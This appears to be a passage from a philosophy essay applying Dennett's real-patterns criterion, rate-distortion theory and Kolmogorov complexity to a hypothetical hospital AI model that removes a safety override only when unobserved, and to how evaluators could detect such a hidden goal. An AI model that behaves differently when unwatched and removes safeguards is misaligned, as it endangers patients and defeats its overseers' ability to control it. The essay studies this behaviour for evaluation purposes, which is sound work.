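The objection does apply to someone who ignores probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the *minimax* rule for cases where nobody knows the prior probabilities. The rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. In the worst case, the hospital loses 5,000,000 units by using the assistant and 1,000,000 by giving it up. Under minimax, the staff should therefore give it up, even if the odds against the exception are a billion to one. Jeffrey objects that people who follow this rule act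 as if nature were playing against them and each lived in the worst of all possible worlds. He allows that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but says we lack an account of when.

AI systems may provide part of that account. Unlike nature, an assistant with a hidden goal might respond to what the hospital's staff want, and it could wait until they are least able to stop it. So when the staff work out what would happen if the assistant had such a goal, they should assume it would act at the worst possible time. The probability that it has the goal still depends on the evidence, so they should not assume that it does.

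## Must the real-patterns criterion take account of stakes?

Keeping belief and action apart assumes there is a fact about which goal the assistant has. For Dennett, a goal is a pattern in behaviour, and the pattern is real if it allows someone to describe the behaviour in fewer bits than a bit map of it would take. Two patterns can both pass this test and still predict different acts. His main example of this concerns a suicide, and he thinks even the death need not show which pattern was right.

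### The Ella case

Jones and Brown, the gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series, now bet on what a woman named Ella will do. Each has an interpretation of her, a set of beliefs, desires and intentions that makes sense of her behaviour, such as "She thinks she should get her queen out early". Dennett borrows W. V. Quine's image of bushes trimmed into the same elephant shape, with the twigs inside arranged differently. Similarly, the two men agree about Ella's general character but differ in the details.

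The details sometimes lead them to bet differently. In the extreme case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

Dennett sorts Brown's and Jones's bets by whether the two men agree and who is right. When they agree and are right, both interpretations look good. When they agree and are wrong, both attribute the miss to noise and accept a loss they had budgeted for. When they disagree, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does. If both men win some of these bets, and neither can find a pattern in the wins that would help him improve his interpretation, Dennett thinks the wins don't show that either is closer to the truth, even though a single win seen alone might appear to refute the loser.

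Dennett applies this to Ella's death. If she kills herself, Jones may count it as noise, which Dennett considers no more unprincipled than Brown doing the same when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Some interpretations are simply wrong. If an interpreter has to explain that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then why she would think that, the interpretation is failing. Jones needs no such explanation, because he never claimed that his pattern had no exceptions.

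Dennett concludes that two systems of belief and desire can be equally real and predict different acts, with no deeper fact to decide between them. He does not think Ella's last moments settle the matter in Brown's favour. He grants that for at least a fraction of a second her brain was carrying out the decision to pull the trigger, and that someone who had looked closely enough might have foreseen it earlier. But that person would have been predicting from the workings of her brain, not from her beliefs and desires. Both interpreters had given up that detail for an account they could use.

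The comparison with steak and lobster is the weak step in this argument. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that Ella mostly does what makes sense given her beliefs and desires. If she slightly prefers lobster, she loses almost nothing by ordering steak, so that order is easy to reconcile with Jones's interpretation. But if she wants to live, she loses nearly everything she values by killing herself. Under the Boltzmann model, her death therefore counts heavily against Jones's interpretation by its own standards, even if we ignore what it means to other people. Jones can reduce this penalty by allowing that people sometimes act in sudden despair or on a false belief, but unless he thinks such acts are common, the death still counts against him far more than the wrong dish.

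### How dangerous are the errors?

Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real does not take harm into account. The test is whether a description of the data is shorter than the bit map, and each wrong dot adds the same amount to the description's length wherever it lies.

His account of how people choose among real patterns does consider stakes. They can prefer a compact description with many errors or a longer one with fewer. He writes that the choice may depend on how quickly and reliably they can spot the simple pattern, how much effort they can spare, and "how dangerous errors are". People seldom make this choice deliberately, because evolution has built much of it into their senses and culture has built more into the way they describe the world. He cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's example of an insect-eating bird, which tracks insects one at a time, and an anteater, which averages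 over a patch of ground full of ants. The bird loses its prey if it misjudges one insect, whereas a single ant makes little difference to the anteater.

These two parts of the account are consistent. The plain and conditional hypotheses can both be real patterns in the hospital assistant's behaviour, and the staff can still have good reason to use the conditional one, because errors at C are dangerous. But evolution and culture shaped people's habits of interpretation around other people and animals, and have had very little time to adjust those habits to AI systems, so an evaluator has to choose between the hypotheses deliberately.

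A pattern can be real without being safe to rely on, but the story of the gamblers obscures this. Jones defends his pattern by saying that it is making him rich, but this works only if his bets are of similar size. Suppose he gains an average of 0.1 units on each of 10,000 small bets, then stakes 5,000 units on Ella's staying alive and loses. He is now 4,000 units down overall, yet his pattern is just as accurate as if he had staked one unit on her.

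### Leaving out detail

*Lossy compression* shortens a description by discarding detail that the receiver can't recover. "Bar code with 25% noise" is lossy because it doesn't record which dots were wrong. Mobile phone networks also use lossy compression for speech. Suñé and Martínez mention in a note to *Real patterns and indispensability* that judging a lossy copy requires a *distortion measure*, a rule for how bad each difference between the original and the copy is.

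Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1959 how short a lossy description can be. In his *rate-distortion theory*, R(D) is the smallest number of bits per item that keeps the average distortion at or below D. For random black and white dots, with every wrong dot counting equally, it is

R(D) = 1 + D log2 D + (1 − D) log2(1 − D)

for values of D up to one half. With D at zero, every dot takes one bit, so a random picture of 900 dots takes 900 bits. If the receiver will accept 11% wrong dots, R(D) is about half a bit, and the picture takes about 450. But if only the 90 dots in the top row matter, 90 bits are enough to send the picture with no distortion at all. The distortion measure decides which dots are worth the bits.

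Suppose the hospital's staff want a short summary of the assistant, with no list of exceptions, and have room for the plain hypothesis and one 20-bit clause. They could add that the assistant uses the wrong printer whenever somebody has renamed one, which accounts for 500 of its 10,000 ordinary errors. Or they could add the clause about C, which accounts for the five removals of the override.

| Summary | Errors it fails to predict | Harm done by those errors |
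|---|---|---|
| Plain hypothesis alone | 10,005 | 5,010,000 units |
| With the printer clause | 9,505 | 5,009,500 units |
| With the clause about C | 10,000 | 10,000 units |

The printer clause is a hundred times as useful as the clause about C if the staff count errors, but the clause about C is 10,000 times as useful if they weight errors by harm. The staff don't need a precise figure for the harm, because the clause about C is more useful if one removal counts for more than 100 ordinary errors. They need to base the weight on the situation rather than the outcome to avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

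The staff face this choice only because space is short. At a 1% error rate, predicting the 500 printer errors saves about 3,315 bits and predicting the five removals saves 33. Both clauses save more than the 20 bits they take, so the shortest lossless description includes both, whatever the stakes.

### Can harm make a pattern real?

One could also include the distortion measure in the test of reality, so that a pattern is real if it gives a short description with little harm-weighted error. This has some appeal, because real patterns in science usually discard detail. The ideal gas laws, Ladyman's example in *Patterns All The Way Up*, use three quantities to describe a system with about 10^23 degrees of freedom and recover its behaviour only approximately. The test therefore seems to need some measure of what a pattern may leave out, and harm is a natural candidate.

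But a lossy description can be short even when there is no pattern. The description of the random picture shrank to 450 bits when the receiver accepted some errors, and to 90 when most of the dots didn't matter. Random data could therefore pass a test that required only a short description with little weighted error.

To avoid this, the test has to compare a description with what the same number of bits could achieve on random data. Describing the bars in frame A takes a few dozen bits and gets a quarter of the dots wrong. Describing random dots that accurately would take about 170 bits, so the bars pass. In the lossless version of the test, the description of the bars also had to fit within about 170 bits, so allowing errors doesn't change the result.

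Once the test includes this comparison, harm no longer affects the result for the hospital. The length of the clause about C already allows for the number of exceptions an analyst could have tried, and the clause is 13 bits ahead whether or not the five decisions endangered patients. The harm doesn't make the pattern in those decisions any more real, though it gives the staff a good reason to examine them first.

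### Are both patterns real?

Keeping Dennett's test unchanged and accepting both patterns is simpler. The plain hypothesis saves about 919,000 bits, and the conditional one saves 13 more, even after counting the bits needed to state its extra clause. Both descriptions are far shorter than the bit map, so both patterns are real.

A stricter definition gives the same verdict. Suñé and Martínez use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(S), which is the length of the shortest program that prints a string S. K(S | T) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also read another string, T. A pattern Q is dispensable for the data D if there is another pattern P such that

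K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q)

In other words, P is simpler than Q, and Q doesn't help someone who already has P. They call a pattern real if, for at least one dataset, it carries information about the data and nothing makes it dispensable.

They wanted to repair a definition from a 2007 book by Ladyman and the philosopher Don Ross. That definition was also meant to exclude redundant patterns, but as they read it, it admits any string that carries some information about the data and is shorter than the shortest program for the whole. In their counterexample, the data consist of 600 megabytes of random digits written out twice. The first 200 megabytes are a real pattern, since they recur. But a string made of those 200 megabytes and another 200 of unrelated noise also meets the older definition. It fails the new one, because the first half alone is shorter and carries just as much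 information about the data.

In the hospital, someone who has the conditional hypothesis gains nothing from the plain one, but the plain one isn't dispensable because it is shorter. The conditional hypothesis isn't dispensable either, because it predicts the removals and the plain one doesn't. By contrast, adding a clause about poisoning the water supply next March would make the conditional hypothesis longer without helping it predict anything in the log, so the extended version is dispensable.

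This verdict holds only in principle, because Kolmogorov complexity also varies by a constant with the choice of programming language. The program that Suñé and Martínez write to join two copies of a string takes 54 bytes, or 432 bits. That is negligible beside 600 megabytes but about 13 times the 33 bits at issue in the hospital case.

Dennett's reason for accepting both patterns in Ella's case also doesn't apply in the hospital. He assumed that both men would win some of their disagreements and that neither could learn from the wins. At C, the conditional hypothesis is right in all five disagreements, and a defender of the plain hypothesis could improve it by adding a clause. Further cases therefore settle this dispute, though Dennett denies that they must always do so.

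It would apply if there had been only one removal. A single win can't show a pattern in the wins, and its 6.6 bits are too few to justify adding a 20-bit clause. Ella can die only once, and an assistant that permanently removes the override needs to do so only once. Some of the gravest acts are therefore among those for which a record of behaviour is least likely to settle the dispute.

### Securing the rare pattern without stakes

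A pattern is *projectible* if it holds in cases that nobody has yet observed. Ladyman takes a real pattern to be something indispensable to projectible generalisations, which predict and explain how the world behaves. Such generalisations also support conclusions about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, Newton's law of gravitation implies that the Earth's orbit would be less stable without the Moon, even though nobody can test this directly.

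A fire alarm shows why this helps with rare behaviour. Suppose an alarm has been silent for ten years because there has been no fire. "It sounds when there is smoke" is a better description of the alarm than "it never sounds", even though both fit the ten-year record perfectly and the first takes more bits. Anyone can confirm this by holding a smoking match under the alarm, however rarely fires break out. Likewise, the conditional hypothesis is a claim about what the assistant would do at C, and it can be true in a year when C never arises.

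Projectibility also separates the clause about C from clauses that fit by accident. An analyst who searches 10,000 random errors long enough may find an odd condition that covers five of them. When that condition next arises, the assistant will probably do its job properly, since it errs only 1% of the time. If the clause about C is right, the assistant will remove the override again. The staff need new cases to see the difference, and may have to stage them.

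Ladyman thinks scientists accept an object when independent kinds of evidence agree on it. Researchers proposed tectonic plates to explain geological and fossil evidence, but generally accepted them only after magnetic data from the ocean floor also supported them. He considers the Game of Life a misleading model of science partly because its patterns appear in only one kind of data, the cells. A goal that appeared only in a log of actions would have the same limitation. If the assistant's internal activity also changed when the staff stopped watching, and its training had rewarded it for gaining control at such times, the three kinds of evidence would support the exception far better than the log alone. None of this evidence depends on how much harm the removals do.

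Explanatory power can also support a rare pattern. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) proposes a rule he calls Dennett's Criterion, under which whether a pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, particularly for explanation and reliable prediction. His example is a sealed box of water. A theory of the individual atoms does not include a fluid, but fluid dynamics explains large-scale behaviour that would be hopeless to calculate atom by atom, so the fluid is real. In the hospital, the conditional hypothesis explains why the assistant removed the override on all five occasions when it could do so unobserved. Under the plain hypothesis this is a coincidence. It would be just as much of a coincidence if the five errors had been misplaced commas, so the explanatory advantage does not depend on the stakes.

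The conditional hypothesis is more useful to people in danger, so the word "useful" might let considerations of harm back into the criterion. Wallace limits this by separating facts about a system from the choice of words for them. It is a purely mathematical fact that the atoms approximately follow the equations of fluid dynamics, but convenience partly determines which objects we name when describing the result. Similarly, it is a fact that the assistant acts differently when nobody is watching, but convenience partly determines whether we say "it has a second goal" or "its goal has an exception".

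Wallace is also more demanding than Dennett about what underlies a pattern. He expects researchers to be able to understand the mechanisms that make the intentional stance work for a person, and that limit it in cases such as brain damage or LSD use. If they found a mechanism that explained why Jones's interpretation of Ella failed on the day she died, Jones could no longer dismiss the failure as noise.

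By these criteria the rare pattern is real, but so are many others. The printer clause, for example, holds in new cases and explains 500 errors. A system as complicated as the assistant may have thousands of such quirks, all equally real. The staff can't test for all of them, and neither projectibility nor explanatory power gives them a reason to start with the override.

### Who chooses the situations?

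Projectibility concerns what the assistant would do rather than what it did, but somebody has to decide which possible situations count. Suppose an evaluator builds a test of 1,000 decisions, half of them at C. Encoding the results with the plain hypothesis then takes about 3,360 bits, more than three times as many as the bit map. By Dennett's test, the plain hypothesis is not a real pattern in these results, although it saved 92% of the bits in the hospital's log of the same assistant's decisions. Encoding the test results with the conditional hypothesis takes about 68 bits, including those for its clause.

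Suñé and Martínez describe an extreme version of this problem. Anyone can write out a random string twice, and the string is then a real pattern in the result. They answer that the dataset must come from the world, through actual empirical research, but leave open what that requires. This answer is hard to apply to AI systems because evaluators make up many of the test situations. An assistant's response to a staged override may still be good evidence of how it would respond to a real one.

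A comparison with physics suggests that an evaluator's purpose can determine which cases to test, but not whether a description works in those cases. Ladyman quotes James Clerk Maxwell's definition of a material particle as a body so small that, for the purposes of the investigation, one can neglect the distances between its parts. For some purposes even a planet is a particle, but no purpose makes classical mechanics work for electrons. Similarly, the hospital can include unobserved access to the override in its tests because it fears the consequences, and a newsletter's office can leave it out. Neither decision changes what the assistant would do with that access. The evaluator should state the choice before testing, since otherwise it is easy to pick the cases that favour one hypothesis.

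Every pattern also has limits. A real pendulum swings regularly only for a while, and, as Ladyman notes, any such claim about things on Earth assumes that no asteroid is about to hit. Nobody concludes that the regular swing is unreal. "The assistant pursues the hospital's goals while the staff are watching" can likewise be a real, projectible pattern. The plain hypothesis is wrong because it has no such limit, and the conditional hypothesis describes one situation where the pattern stops. This explains the hospital case better than positing two equally real patterns that contradict each other. It may also fit Ella's case, if Jones understood her on ordinary days but not when she was in despair.

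### Do a system's goals depend on who is at risk?

Suppose the hospital and the newsletter's office run identical copies of the assistant and have identical logs. If whether a pattern is real depended partly on harm, the hospital's copy could have an exception in its goal that the office's copy lacked. Moving the patients to another building might then remove the exception without anyone changing the assistant. Goal hypotheses would be useless for prediction, since both copies would act alike the next time C arose. This objection defeats any proposal to include human stakes in the test for which patterns are real. It is harder to say whether a Dennettian who leaves stakes out still makes goals depend on the observer.

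Mulder (2024), in *The Classical Stance*, raises a similar question about quantum mechanics. Wallace, who defends the many-worlds interpretation, counts the worlds as real patterns in the quantum state. Physicists can describe that state in many mathematically equivalent ways, but only some of the descriptions contain patterns that behave like the familiar world. Mulder distinguishes a weaker sense of "real", which covers every pattern in the state, from a stronger sense, in which only the useful patterns count as objects. He argues that the mathematics doesn't require anyone to conclude that useful patterns are real in the stronger sense.

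By "useful," Wallace means useful for explaining and predicting. Mulder acknowledges that he doesn't mean useful to one person or another, since people have different goals and Wallace denies that the existence of tigers is just a pragmatic matter. In Wallace's sense, the conditional hypothesis is equally useful for both copies of the assistant, so both have the exception, though the hospital has more reason to worry about it.

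Another way to keep interests out is to treat every pattern as real. McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that if any pattern in data is real, all of them must be. One can divide a dataset into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and the "noise" is only the part that doesn't interest anyone at the moment. Sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, and some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the Earth's mass is uneven. It is also 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, for reasons that include tides, winds and currents. Someone who studies the shape of the planet can treat the difference at the canal as noise, while someone who looks after the canal can't, but the difference has causes in both cases.

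McAllister's view fits the five removals well, since they are negligible in a study of password resets but may still have a cause of their own. However, it also implies that the clause fitted to five random errors is as real as the clause about C. He holds that any distinction between real and spurious patterns must show up in the data, and that the criteria others have proposed, including projectibility and short description, are insufficient to draw it. A Dennettian can reply that the distinction shows up in new data, where the accidental clause fails about 99 times in 100. Some accidental clauses will survive any finite test, so in practice the distinction is one of degree. This is enough to predict what the assistant will do, though perhaps not to list everything that exists.

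Tyler Millhouse wants a firmer kind of realism than Dennett's. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) considers how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a particular pattern, and argues that a short program can do this if the system really has the pattern. The length of that program doesn't depend on who is in danger. But the proposal relies on a measure of similarity as well as simplicity, and the similarity measure must specify how much each mismatch counts. If the five removals count as five mismatches in a million, the assistant is an excellent match for the hospital's goals. The problem of weighting errors may therefore recur in the measure of similarity.

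Dennett replies that interests affect which patterns people notice. Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that humans miss, but those patterns would already have been there. Interests can't make a pattern predict successfully, though. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling astrology's elaborate system of patterns, but never by betting on it. Similarly, a hospital that feared Tuesdays could study the log closely, but it would find an exception that held up on later Tuesdays only if the assistant really behaved differently then.

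Dennett accepts that the choice between two equally real patterns is up to the observer. This is hard to accept in Ella's case. Her friends may want to know whether she had wanted to die for months, and they may have to be told that two interpretations fit and nothing decides between them. It is less troubling in the hospital case, because the staff mainly need to know what the assistant will do the next time it can remove the override unobserved. That question has an answer even if there is no further fact about what the assistant wants.

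A goal hypothesis can include what is at stake for the agent without making goals depend on the observer. An assistant that wants to protect patients has more at stake in the hospital than in the office. Who is at risk therefore affects the evidence about that goal, but only because the hypothesis is that the assistant cares about those people.
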